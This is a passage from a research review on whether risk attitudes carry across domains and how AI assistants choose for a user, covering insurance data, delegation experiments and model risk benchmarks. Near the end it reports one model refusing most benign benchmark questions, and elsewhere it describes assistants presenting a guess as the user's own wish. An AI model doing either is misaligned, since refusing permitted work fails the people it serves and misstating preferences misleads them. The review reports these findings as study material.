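These correlations may understate how consistent the employees' attitudes were, because each menu had only a few options. For example, 100 people could have exactly the same order of risk aversion in two domains. If the risky option is so poor in one domain that only the boldest person takes it, and so good in the other that only the most cautious person refuses it, the correlation between their choices is about 0.01. In an earlier version of the study, Einav and colleagues calculated what correlations they would see if each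 employee had a single attitude to risk. The calculated correlations were close to the real ones for pairs of insurance choices but considerably higher for the 401(k), so coarse menus are unlikely to explain the weak link between insurance and investment.

Einav and colleagues also estimated how many employees could have had one level of risk aversion throughout. They assumed that an employee values each insurance option as

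average of u(wealth − λ × out-of-pocket cost − premium)

where the average is over the costs that similar employees had. The number λ is the same for everyone but can differ between domains. If λ is 0.5, employees choose as if they expected to pay only half of the true costs. Each choice is then compatible with a range of risk aversion, and an employee counts as consistent if the ranges from all six choices overlap.

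The researchers searched for the values of λ that made the most employees consistent, and reached just over 30%. When they assumed correct beliefs in every domain (λ = 1), the share fell to 5.3% in their text, or 8% in their table. Letting λ vary only for the 401(k) raised it to 28%. So the employees as a group seem to have treated investment risk very differently from insurance risk.

The 30% is an upper limit within this model, because the researchers chose λ to maximise it. About 5% of employees took the safest option in every domain and would have counted as consistent whatever λ was. An employee whose ranges don't overlap may still have a single attitude to risk but have misjudged her dental bills. An assistant therefore could not safely use the 30/70 split to determine which users' risk profiles transfer between domains.

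### Car and home insurance

Car and home insurance are much more alike than health insurance and a pension, so people's risk attitudes should be more consistent between them. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether one level of risk aversion could explain each household's choice of deductibles for both car and home insurance. They rejected this hypothesis, and many households seemed more risk averse about their homes than about their cars.

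Their test assumed that people knew their true chance of making a claim and maximised expected utility. A household that overestimated the chance of a burst pipe would therefore appear especially averse to risk at home. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, allowed for this possibility. They studied 4,170 American households, each with separate deductibles for car collisions, other damage to the car, and the home.

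Suppose Dana has a 10% chance of making a claim on her home. Reducing her deductible from $1,000 to $500 costs $60 a year, and reducing it again to $250 costs another $45. She chooses $500. If she values money linearly and gives a claim the weight Ω in her decision, then the first reduction must have been worth its price to her and the second must not:

500 × Ω ≥ 60, so Ω ≥ 0.12

250 × Ω ≤ 45, so Ω ≤ 0.18

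She therefore acts as if a claim had a 12 to 18% chance. Her choices of the other two deductibles each give a similar range, at a different true probability. Her three choices are consistent if a single rule that always gives more weight to more likely claims can produce a weight within each range.

The researchers could not explain the choices of about 13% of households with any version of their model. Of the remaining 3,629, four in five fitted a rule of this kind with linear utility, but only two in five fitted ordinary expected utility with correct probabilities. The first model is looser, which helps it fit more households, but it still did substantially better in a test that allows for this. Many households that appear to have one attitude to risk for cars and another for homes may therefore be overweighting small probabilities in both.

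This would be encouraging for transfer if the weights reflected a settled attitude to risk, like Buchak's function r. But they could also reflect mistaken beliefs, and these data cannot distinguish the two. Dana's assistant would have to show her the right figure and see whether she still wanted the $500 deductible, as with the misread leaflet about her treatment. It could not use other people's weights instead, because the single rule that came closest to everyone's ranges explained all three choices for only about one in five of the households whose own choices fitted such a rule.

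How households rank in their willingness to take risks can also change with the size of the stakes. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, added two choices of liability insurance, which covers harm to other people, to three choices of deductible. Households kept their rank across choices with similar stakes, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. A person's willingness to risk an extra $500 on her car may therefore be a poor guide to how much cover she wants against a ruinous lawsuit, although both are insurance decisions about money.

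### What else can look like a risk attitude

Most of the apparent stability in employees' risk attitudes in the Alcoa records probably came from people leaving their earlier choices in place. Between 2004 and 2005, when the menu stayed the same, employees' choices correlated at 0.85 to 0.9. Between 2003 and 2004, when the company replaced the menu, the correlation for health insurance was only 0.198. If Dana set up her portfolio ten years ago and never looked at it again, her assistant would be learning from a decision she may no longer remember.

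But inertia does not seem to explain the weak link between insurance and investment. Newly hired employees had made all six choices recently, and their health insurance choices were even less closely related to their 401(k) choices than other employees' were.

Private knowledge may also make choices look cautious. As Ericson, Kircher and colleagues point out in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences Using Choice from Insurance Menus*, people may buy a lot of insurance because they dislike risk or because they expect to need it. Someone who knows she will need an operation next year picks a low deductible, whatever her attitude to risk. Einav and colleagues tried to account for this with the employees' medical histories and later claims. In one of their models, this reduced the average correlation across all pairs of choices only from 0.19 to 0.16, but it removed the small correlation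 between the 401(k) and disability insurance. Claims are an imperfect guide to what people knew, so private knowledge may explain more of the correlation than this adjustment suggests.

Ericson and colleagues show that an analyst can separate the two explanations without claims data by observing how people choose from different menus. An assistant can simply ask Dana whether she expects any large medical bills.

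Menus can also bundle risk with other features. Alcoa's riskiest health plan had a $3,000 family deductible but included $1,250 a year in a tax-free account for medical costs, so an employee might have chosen it for the tax advantage. When Einav and colleagues left out everyone in that plan, the correlation between health and drug insurance fell from 0.45 to 0.23, and the one between health insurance and the 401(k) fell from 0.06 to 0.01. Part of the fall may have come from removing the sixth of employees who took the most risk on health insurance, since a narrower range of people usually gives lower correlations. Still, Dana's choice of a high-deductible plan might reflect its tax advantage more than her attitude to risk.

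Misunderstanding is harder to detect, because a confused choice looks much like a deliberate one in the records. The link between health insurance and 401(k) choices was stronger among employees who were older, earned more or had adjusted their investments during the year. These employees may have more consistent attitudes or make fewer mistakes in acting on them. But the correlation was only about 0.08 among those who had adjusted their investments, so a portfolio is not a good guide to insurance choices even for people with financial experience.

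### Choices and questionnaires

*Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a survey from the British lockdown that also found a weak link between ratings and tasks, as Frey and colleagues had. Lottery choices correlated 0.14 with DOSPERT scores and 0.22 with answers to the general risk question from the German panel survey, while the two questionnaires correlated 0.48 with each other. An assistant that combined a questionnaire score with a lottery result could therefore be averaging measures of two different things.

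Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Risk preferences and field behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) cites several studies in which measured risk aversion was related to health, education, finances or occupation, and several others in which it did not predict people's behaviour. This evidence therefore doesn't consistently support either method of building a profile.

Results from questionnaires and field choices agree most closely that people take similar levels of risk in similar decisions, and that the risks they take in investing are a poor guide to the risks they take with health. But the health items in the DOSPERT questionnaire concern physical dangers, whereas an employee who chose a higher health insurance deductible was risking money.

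Alcoa's health plans offered the same doctors and treatments but differed in how much of the bill they paid, so an employee with the riskiest plan could still have chosen the most cautious treatment every time she fell ill. The Alcoa study is therefore directly relevant to Dana's deductible, and its results suggest that her assistant should look at her other insurance before her shares.

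## Experiments in which an AI agent chooses for a particular person

Dana's assistant has to turn information about her into a choice, which adds a source of error that studies of people alone don't have. Even if her investment record contained everything needed to set her deductible, the assistant might misread or ignore it. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well AI agents choose for particular people. In the main experiment on risk, the agent's information and its task come from the same domain. Most of the tests that cross domains don't involve risk.

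### Past choices or written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their attitude to risk better by describing it or by letting an agent see what they chose. Their 267 participants, all American adults, first chose between two lotteries 13 times. Each participant then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose lotteries for her, and could look back at her 13 choices while writing. Finally, she made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare them with an agent's.

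For each participant, Ellis and Huang set up one agent that saw her first 13 choices and another that saw only the instructions she wrote. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants had a reason to write their instructions carefully, because their bonus depended on one randomly drawn choice, which could be their own or an agent's. The table shows how often agents with different information matched the participant's new choices.

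| What the agent received | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her choices, both on easy questions | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

A standard economic model, which fitted a utility curve to each person's 13 choices and allowed for random mistakes, matched 75%. The difference from the agent's 74% was not statistically significant, so the agent learned about as much from the choices as this simple model did.

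An agent given no information about the person was still right 65% of the time, so most of the agents' success did not depend on such information. Giving the agent her 13 past choices cut its 35% error rate by about a quarter, and giving it her instructions instead cut it by about a sixth. The averages include two easy questions, on which the agent with past choices matched 99% of answers. On the other 11 questions, it matched about 70% and the agent with instructions matched about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

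The agent did as well with two of a person's past choices as with that person's written instructions, as long as the choices came from the harder questions. Nearly everyone answers the easy questions the same way, so those answers reveal little about a particular person. An assistant might therefore learn more from two well-chosen questions than from asking a user to describe their attitude to risk. People's descriptions seem to leave a lot out. Instructions that Claude wrote from the same choices were more than six times as long as the participants' own and closed most of the gap.

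The instructions worked worst for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. Six of the 13 questions in each set tested for patterns named after the economist Maurice Allais. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so switching violates expected utility theory.

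Three quarters of participants showed at least one such pattern, or its reverse, in the first set. Among those who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 2.6 percentage points for the agent with past choices and by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But an agent's match rate also rises when it repeats a pattern that the person might want to correct if somebody pointed it out.

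Participants were poor judges of which agent suited them. The agent using past choices did better for 46% and the one using instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked participants to pick one of the two agents, only 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly more than half. They did care about accuracy, since 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. If Dana tells her assistant to follow her written instructions and ignore her record, she has decided what it may use, but she may be wrong about which would predict her choices better.

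Ellis and Huang got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, except when an agent had both the user's instructions and her record, and the two pointed to different choices. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Whether the instructions or the record should prevail is a question about authority, and how often the agent favored the instructions depended on which company's model it ran on.

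This experiment doesn't test transfer between domains. Both sets of questions were money lotteries with stated odds, and most of the second set were slight variations on the first. The 74% therefore measures success within one domain, under conditions that suit the agent well. An agent that had to choose medical treatments for a person based on their lottery choices would probably do worse, but this experiment doesn't measure how much worse.

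### Imaginary people

An assistant may have a description of its user but no record of her choices. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested whether models can infer risk preferences from a description in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They had a large model write 400 personas (short biographies of imaginary people) and gave them to two small models, Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

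In the first task, the models classified each persona as risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse. Llama classified 44% of the men but only 4% of the women as risk loving, and OLMo's figures were 66% and 4.5%. In the second task, the models divided $10 between a share fund and government notes. Llama put an average of $6.33 into shares for men and $5.11 for women. In the third task, the models chose between gambles and sure sums. When Liu and colleagues fitted these choices with prospect theory, which gives gains and losses separate value curves, the differences between men and women almost vanished.

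Liu and colleagues count the first two tasks as successes because women and older people are also more cautious on average in studies of real people. But the models exaggerated the difference. At most 15% of Holt and Laury's participants were risk seeking in any condition, far below the share of men that either model called risk loving. An agent that guessed this way would give many cautious men a portfolio meant for risk-loving investors.

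Liu and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of statements, such as one in favour of risky bets and one against. For each persona, training raised the probability of the statement that matched the persona's risk label and lowered the probability of the other. The labels came from a model's answers to the first task, so the training could pass on that model's stereotypes.

After training, the models' choices moved in the intended direction for new personas, but often not far enough. The fitted parameter λ measures how heavily losses count compared with gains, and a value above 1 means that losses count more. For personas who avoid risk with both gains and losses, training raised Llama's λ from 0.32 to 0.55. Even after training, losses counted for only about half as much as gains, although these personas are supposed to be cautious.

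Training hardly changed how the model valued gains. The exponent of the value curve ended up at 1.212 for the most cautious personas and 1.213 for the boldest. If we ignore how the model weights probabilities, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $56 with either exponent, which is more than its average payoff of $50. The trained model would therefore still choose this gamble over a sure $50 for a cautious user.

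Another weakness is that personas can't prove a prediction wrong. One of the test personas, Alexandra, buys cryptocurrencies and goes skydiving. Another, Emma, is an accountant who buys government bonds, gardens, and avoids risk "in any decision". If researchers used such characters to test whether risk attitudes transfer between domains, they would find that they do, because whoever wrote the characters assumed that people take similar risks everywhere. The test would leave out bold investors who are careful about their health, whom Frey, Duncan and Weber found to be fairly common.

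### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a model that is given a real person's answers to many questions and predicts how that person would answer new ones. This is a better test than using personas because the predictions can be checked against the real person's answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Its twins were 71.72% accurate on average across 17 tasks, which was 87.67% of the accuracy that people achieved when they answered the same questions again. This implies that people matched their earlier answers about 82% of the time. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the questions include ten tests of economic preferences and 21 tasks from behavioural economics. However, an average over all tasks does not show how well the twins captured anyone's attitude to risk.

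Such figures can look impressive even without any information about the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins on types of questions that their source data did not cover. Twins given a person's full set of answers had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only the person's demographic details and 0.629 for random answers. Hundreds of personal answers thus improved accuracy very little beyond what demographic facts such as age and sex provided.

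The accuracy numbers are so high partly because the measure gives credit for answers close to the person's own. If people's true answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a twin that always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. Its answers would roughly match everyone's level but wouldn't show how people rank relative to one another. Real answers are not spread so evenly, but an accuracy of 0.75 alone can't rule out a twin that gives the same answer for everyone.

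*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires, which do not measure risk taking. Many models had a low average error because their predictions stayed close to typical scores, and only a few combinations of model and trait predicted individuals convincingly. To learn whether Dana's investment record helps her assistant choose a treatment, a developer should therefore compare that assistant with one that knows only her age, sex and income.

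### Memories that help and memories that intrude

Developers of personalised agents often assume that some preferences hold in every context. According to *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a 2026 survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues, behavioural preferences (such as tone and personality-related traits) are often stable across tasks, while topical preferences (such as interests and dislikes) depend more on context. Attitudes to risk don't fit neatly into either group, since they share a weak general factor but also differ greatly between domains.

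The best evidence on real users comes from shopping. In *MemoryCD*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models the histories of Amazon reviewers and asked the models to predict how many stars, from one to five, each person would give a product. For home and kitchen products, GPT-5 was off by 0.43 stars on average when it had no history. The error fell to 0.30 when it had the person's reviews of electronics, but reviews of books hardly helped. If the electronics reviews had helped only by showing how generous a person is with stars, the book reviews should have helped about as much. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to people judging electronics and kitchen products by similar qualities, such as brand and durability.

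More information did not always improve predictions. When GPT-5 received the reviews of electronics, books and personal care products together, its error rose to about 0.35 stars. The same combination gave its best results when the task was to rank products by how much they would interest the person. A delegate that combined everything it knew about Dana could likewise do worse than one that used only her most similar past decisions. But no prediction in this benchmark involves risk, and the user loses nothing if the model misjudges a star rating.

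In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could use a person's preferences from other domains when it had none about the question itself. Models answered 25.75% of the four-choice questions correctly when given no preferences, about the same as guessing, and 29.25% when given five preferences that reflected a mixture of personality traits. When all five reflected the trait behind the question, accuracy rose to 63%. In practice, nobody labels a user's preferences by trait, and the researchers' own method of finding the right ones reached only 43%.

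The dataset comes close to covering risk attitudes through neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety. Zhao and colleagues assume that anxious people look for safety, so they would expect an anxious traveller to prefer a three-hour layover to a tight connection. Even with matching preferences, accuracy was only 50% for high neuroticism and 45% for low. The design also favours transfer between domains. A model generated most of the material around personality traits, so a trait connects the domains in the data whether or not it does in real people.

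Other benchmarks also find that models struggle to apply a preference to a new situation. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models generally did worse on preferences they had to infer from a stated one than on the stated preference itself, although reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a training method that roughly halved the loss in quality when a model writes for a user in a new domain, though neither paper's result concerns risk.

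The opposite failure is to use a memory where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without a memory system on 1,700 questions built around the conversation histories of 20 users. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26.2 to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to anything in memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 out of 100 without a memory system and 37.97 with one of the more sophisticated systems. Some drop was inevitable, since a model without memories can hardly misuse them, but this one is very large. The memory systems often retrieved irrelevant memories instead of returning nothing, and the models paid more attention to those memories than to the question.

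Dana's complaint to her employer resembles the tasks in the benchmark *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), in which models write to third parties and have to decide which of the user's stored preferences are appropriate. Models that followed preferences more faithfully also applied them more often where they should not have. Neither asking the models to be selective nor better reasoning fully solved the problem. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules". *PersistBench* (2026) also found high failure rates when memories from one domain could leak into another, and suggests letting the domain of the task determine which memories a model uses. A delegate with the same fault might word Dana's letter bluntly because she buys volatile shares.

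### Risk scores and advice on people's own dilemmas

The closest thing to a test of transfer involving risk is an experiment on advice. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) had 254 people in the United States and Britain complete DOSPERT and choose between lotteries and guaranteed sums, with a chance of being paid for one of their choices. Each person also described two risky dilemmas from their own life, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. Participants then compared two unlabelled replies to each dilemma, one from Grok 4.20, which tends to give bold advice, and one from GPT 5.6 Terra, which is more cautious.

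People with higher DOSPERT scores liked the bolder model's advice slightly more, but the scores explained only 1.7% of the variation in preferences, a correlation of about 0.13. Someone at the 90th percentile on DOSPERT would, on average, be at about the 57th percentile for liking bold advice. Lottery choices did not predict these preferences.

The average rating was −0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly prefers the cautious model) to 2 (strongly prefers the bold one). Someone at the 90th percentile on DOSPERT has a predicted rating of about −0.3, so she would probably still prefer the cautious advice. On this evidence, an assistant that gave Dana bold advice because of her high score would usually be making a mistake.

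People may also have preferred one model's replies for reasons other than risk, such as style. Fish and colleagues checked for this by having other models rewrite the replies, but only models rated the rewritten versions. Their DOSPERT score averages all five domains, so the result concerns a general score more than transfer between domains. No agent received a person's profile or made a choice for that person.

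Fish and colleagues had 29 models answer all 508 dilemmas, with no profile of the writer and only the dilemma to read. They found no detectable relation between the writer's DOSPERT score and how often the models recommended the riskier option, but the models' own scores did predict their advice. A user who describes her problem without mentioning her attitude to risk may therefore get advice that reflects the model's attitude more than hers.

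### The missing experiment

A direct test would profile people in one domain, have an agent choose for them in another, and compare its choices with what they choose and what they approve of on reflection. None of the experiments above does all of this. The nearest work in medicine, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), examines how people experience an AI agent acting as a patient's proxy in planning future care. It describes research on such proxies as at an early stage. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained a model to follow a particular utility function and then gave it DOSPERT. This procedure tests whether a risk attitude spreads across domains within a model, but not whether it suits any user.

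Suppose researchers recruited people with investment accounts who were about to choose their health insurance. The experiment could run as follows.

1. Each participant shares her investment record and answers questions about investing. She also answers an equally long set of questions about insurance.
2. Several copies of the same agent choose a deductible for her. One knows nothing about her, one knows her age, sex and income, one also has her investment profile, and one has her insurance answers instead. Another has a stranger's investment profile.
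3. She chooses her own deductible before she sees any of the agents' choices, and makes some of the decisions again a few weeks later.
4. She receives accurate figures about her likely medical costs, compares her choice with an agent's without knowing which is which, and says which she would keep.
5. She says whether she would let an agent make this decision from her investment record, and whether she would want to approve the result first.

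The experiment needs the agent that knows nothing about Dana because models have risk attitudes of their own, which *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures across domains. Giving the agent the stranger's profile would show whether it uses what is particular to Dana or becomes bolder whenever it reads about shares. Her repeated decisions would set an upper limit on any agent's accuracy. A similar experiment could use medical treatments, but only with hypothetical outcomes.

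The share of the agent's choices that match the person's would be a poor main result. Suppose 20% of people would choose the bolder of Dana's two treatments, and that attitudes to money and health gambles correlate at 0.34, as in the experiment that gave the same people both. If both attitudes follow a bell curve, someone at the 90th percentile for money has about a 33% chance of choosing the bold treatment, so the best single guess is still the mild one. The guess would change only for people above roughly the 99th percentile. An agent that used the profile perfectly would match hardly more choices than one that ignored it. Researchers should instead have the agent state probabilities, and check whether about a third of people like Dana do choose the bold treatment. They should also measure how much harm each error does, because a deductible that is slightly too high matters less than one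 the user can't afford to pay.

Researchers need to measure approval separately from how well an agent predicts choices. Dana may change her mind about the deductible after seeing accurate figures, and she may object to an agent using her brokerage account even if it predicts her choice exactly. Wheeler and colleagues found that people were less willing to automate a task if they worried about losing personal fulfilment, a concern that greater accuracy would not address. They suggest letting users control separately how much of a task an agent carries out and how much authority it has. People may also approve of almost any choice that looks sensible. Researchers could test for this by showing some participants a choice that an agent had made for somebody else.

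Such an experiment would need about 780 participants, nearly three times as many as Ellis and Huang had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between the profile and the new choices. It would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05, which is typical of those between Alcoa employees' investment and insurance choices.

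## Tests of the AI models' own risk behaviour across domains

Dana's assistant will often have to make decisions that her profile doesn't cover. Her investment score doesn't show how much uncertainty she would accept in a medical treatment, for example, so the assistant's choice will depend on the tendencies of the AI model that runs it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that people who delegate can't say in advance what they want in every possible decision. They had twelve models choose between portfolios that differed in expected return and standard deviation, without telling them how much risk to accept. Every model was risk averse, but some companies' models were more so than others', so the same request could produce quite different portfolios.

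The assistant may also fail to notice that the profile doesn't cover the choice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences settle a choice. An assistant with this fault could recommend the bold treatment and present it as what Dana wants.

### Separating the setting from the numbers

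The broadest test of models' own risk behaviour is *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, which Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in November 2026. They gave nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even chances of a higher or lower amount. They found each model's certainty equivalent by varying the sure amount. Some gambles were over tokens with no stated use. Others were set in thirteen realistic scenarios, seven about an AI system's own affairs, such as its computing power, and six about medicine, investment, farming, public transport, education and conservation.

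To compare years of life with tonnes of grain, they converted each certainty equivalent to a position between the worst outcome (0) and the best (1):

position = (certainty equivalent − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

A risk-neutral model has a position of 0.5. In the medical scenario, patients on the riskier treatment live either 15 or 2 more years. A model with a certainty equivalent of 6 years would have a position of (6 − 2) ÷ (15 − 2), or about 0.31.

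The model's position of 0.31 on the medical gamble looks cautious, but the model might be just as cautious about any gamble with such a wide spread. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore also gave each model dollar gambles with no setting, covering 16 combinations of average payoff and spread, and used the answers to predict its position for a gamble of any shape. If the prediction for the medical gamble were 0.45, the setting would account for a shift of 0.31 − 0.45 = −0.14.

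### Most of the newer models answer the numbers

The full set of 21 situations consists of the 13 scenarios and eight versions of the token gamble. The table shows how many situations shifted a model from its numbers-only baseline.

| Older model | Shifts | Newer model | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |
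| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 |

When there was a single shift, it was always towards caution in the investment scenario. For Sonnet 5, the paper reports this shift in one passage and no shift in another.

Poor arithmetic does not explain why the older models chose options with lower average payoffs. When they did so, five of the seven stated an average in at least 93% of their replies, and it was rarely wrong. More often, they gave the scenario more weight than the average. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the higher average, 93% of its replies never engaged with the scenario, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it decides, but here it is consistent with the choices.

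The trend does not extend to every family. Across the four families in the table plus Llama, Kimi and GLM, settings shifted the older models in 65 of 131 usable cases and the newer ones in 43 of 141. Subtracting the four families in the table leaves 26 shifts for the older Llama, Kimi and GLM models and about 40 for the newer ones. Part of this increase arises because the newer Llama and GLM models are more cautious about bare gambles, which are the baseline, so a similar answer to a scenario counts as a larger shift towards risk.

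The investment scenario casts the model as the manager of a teachers' pension fund. It can choose a fund with a certain return or one that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. Cautious replies mention the fixed pensions that the fund has promised and the manager's duty to the teachers, neither of which applies to Dana's own savings. It is also unclear which choice is risk neutral. The riskier fund returns 7% a year on average, but the average final value of each dollar is

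0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16

and a safe fund would need to return about 8% a year to match that. A model that cared only about average final wealth would therefore look slightly risk seeking on the benchmark's scale.

### Claude Opus 5 responds to the setting

Claude Opus 5 was the main exception among the leading models. It was more cautious than its baseline in nine of the thirteen scenarios and bolder in none. It shifted most in scenarios about an AI's autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. Only seven scenarios concern AI, so at least two of the nine must concern human affairs.

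Some of this caution may have little to do with risk. In one version of the autonomy scenario, Opus 5 could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. It chose the 14 and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If so, it refused the gamble more because extra decisions were worth little to it than because it disliked risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate how much a model values a good from its attitude to risk.

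None of the scenarios involves a model choosing for one particular user. The medical scenario is the closest to Dana's choice of treatment, but in it the model makes a recommendation to all patients with a disease. A policymaker can be fairly sure that about half of those patients will do well, and might reasonably compare average survival, but Dana, as a single patient, would get only one outcome.

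### Stable answers and unstable ones

For four models, Mikaelson and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant details changed the certainty equivalent of one token gamble. When they repeated the same prompt, Opus 5's answers had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens and did not change the others'. The paper wrongly calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable than the other models", when it was the least stable on both measures.

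This instability makes sense if the other three models calculate the average payoff, which stays the same whatever the wording of the question. A model that considers other factors can weight them differently each time. Buchanan and Foster also found that changing an option's place in the menu, or adding a plainly worse portfolio, could alter how strongly a model preferred one option to another. These changes affected the choice itself only when the model was close to indifferent.

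Cautious answers can be stable, though, when a prompt states what a bad result would lead to. When the low outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, rewording moved the position by at most 0.06. When the low outcome was only a smaller quantity, rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. Dana might therefore get steadier choices by telling her assistant that she couldn't pay a medical bill above $3,000 than by calling herself careful.

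The benchmark leaves out several current models. Mikaelson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 but excluded it because it refused too often. It refused 69% of the time when it had to choose tokens for a human. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. They did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or any model from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 series.

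### Choosing for a person

An AI assistant makes choices for someone else, so Mikaelson and colleagues varied who would receive the tokens. The gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the table gives certainty equivalents. Because the sure amounts offered were whole tokens, a risk-neutral model would have a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 instead of 10.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
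|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B also made no meaningful distinction. The difference for Opus 5 is 1.12 tokens, which is smaller than the effect of showing the sure amounts together, so its size might change with the question's format.

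The prompts asked the models to estimate the human's preferences but did not describe the human. The most cautious models may therefore have been guessing what an average person wants, and most people are risk averse. People also often choose more cautiously for others than for themselves.

A reasonable guess about an average person can still be wrong for Dana. If each token were a euro, this would be the coin toss for which her certainty equivalent was 9 euros. She would toss the coin rather than take a sure 8.50 euros, but Opus 5 would take the money for her. She would take a sure 9.20 euros, but GPT-5.6 Sol would toss the coin for her.

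Telling the models that each token was worth $10 to the human made Gemini 3.8 Flash more cautious by 0.67 tokens and Sonnet 5 by 0.25. It had no reliable effect on Opus 5, which was already cautious, or on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Larger sums and harder questions

Another test used dollar gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times its average. The four frontier models in this test became more cautious as the stakes rose, like participants in Holt and Laury's experiments when the prizes were real. Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average payoff to avoid the smallest gamble and 24% to avoid the largest. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

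At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the average payoff, so the models did not have to calculate it. A person with square-root utility and no other wealth would give up about 6.7% of the average payoff at every stake, so that curve could not describe these models. If Dana tries out an assistant on small purchases and then hands it her pension, it may be more cautious with the pension than it was with the purchases.

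Small gambles can also hide differences between models. Fish and colleagues found that models often treat them as maths problems and choose the option with the higher average payoff. Their lottery questions distinguished well between models only when the stakes were at least $1,000. The indifference to who receives the tokens may therefore come partly from using a gamble worth only ten tokens.

Results also depend on whether a test uses gambles or ordinary questions. Most Claude models look fairly bold on DOSPERT but cautious in large lotteries. Opus 5 rated its likelihood of whitewater rafting at high water as 5 out of 7, yet preferred a sure $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. DOSPERT's financial items alone gave a similar mismatch.

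A model's DOSPERT score predicted how boldly it advised people on their own dilemmas, with each extra point on the average adding 5.1 percentage points to how often it recommended the riskier option. Its lottery choices did not predict this, so a developer who wants to know how boldly an assistant will advise Dana about her complaint should not rely on lottery results.

### Do models keep one attitude across domains?

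In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through hidden wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and dividing money among three assets. In each task, the models and people both acted and rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers could then separate risk attitude from perceived risk by comparing how boldly two models acted when they perceived the same danger.

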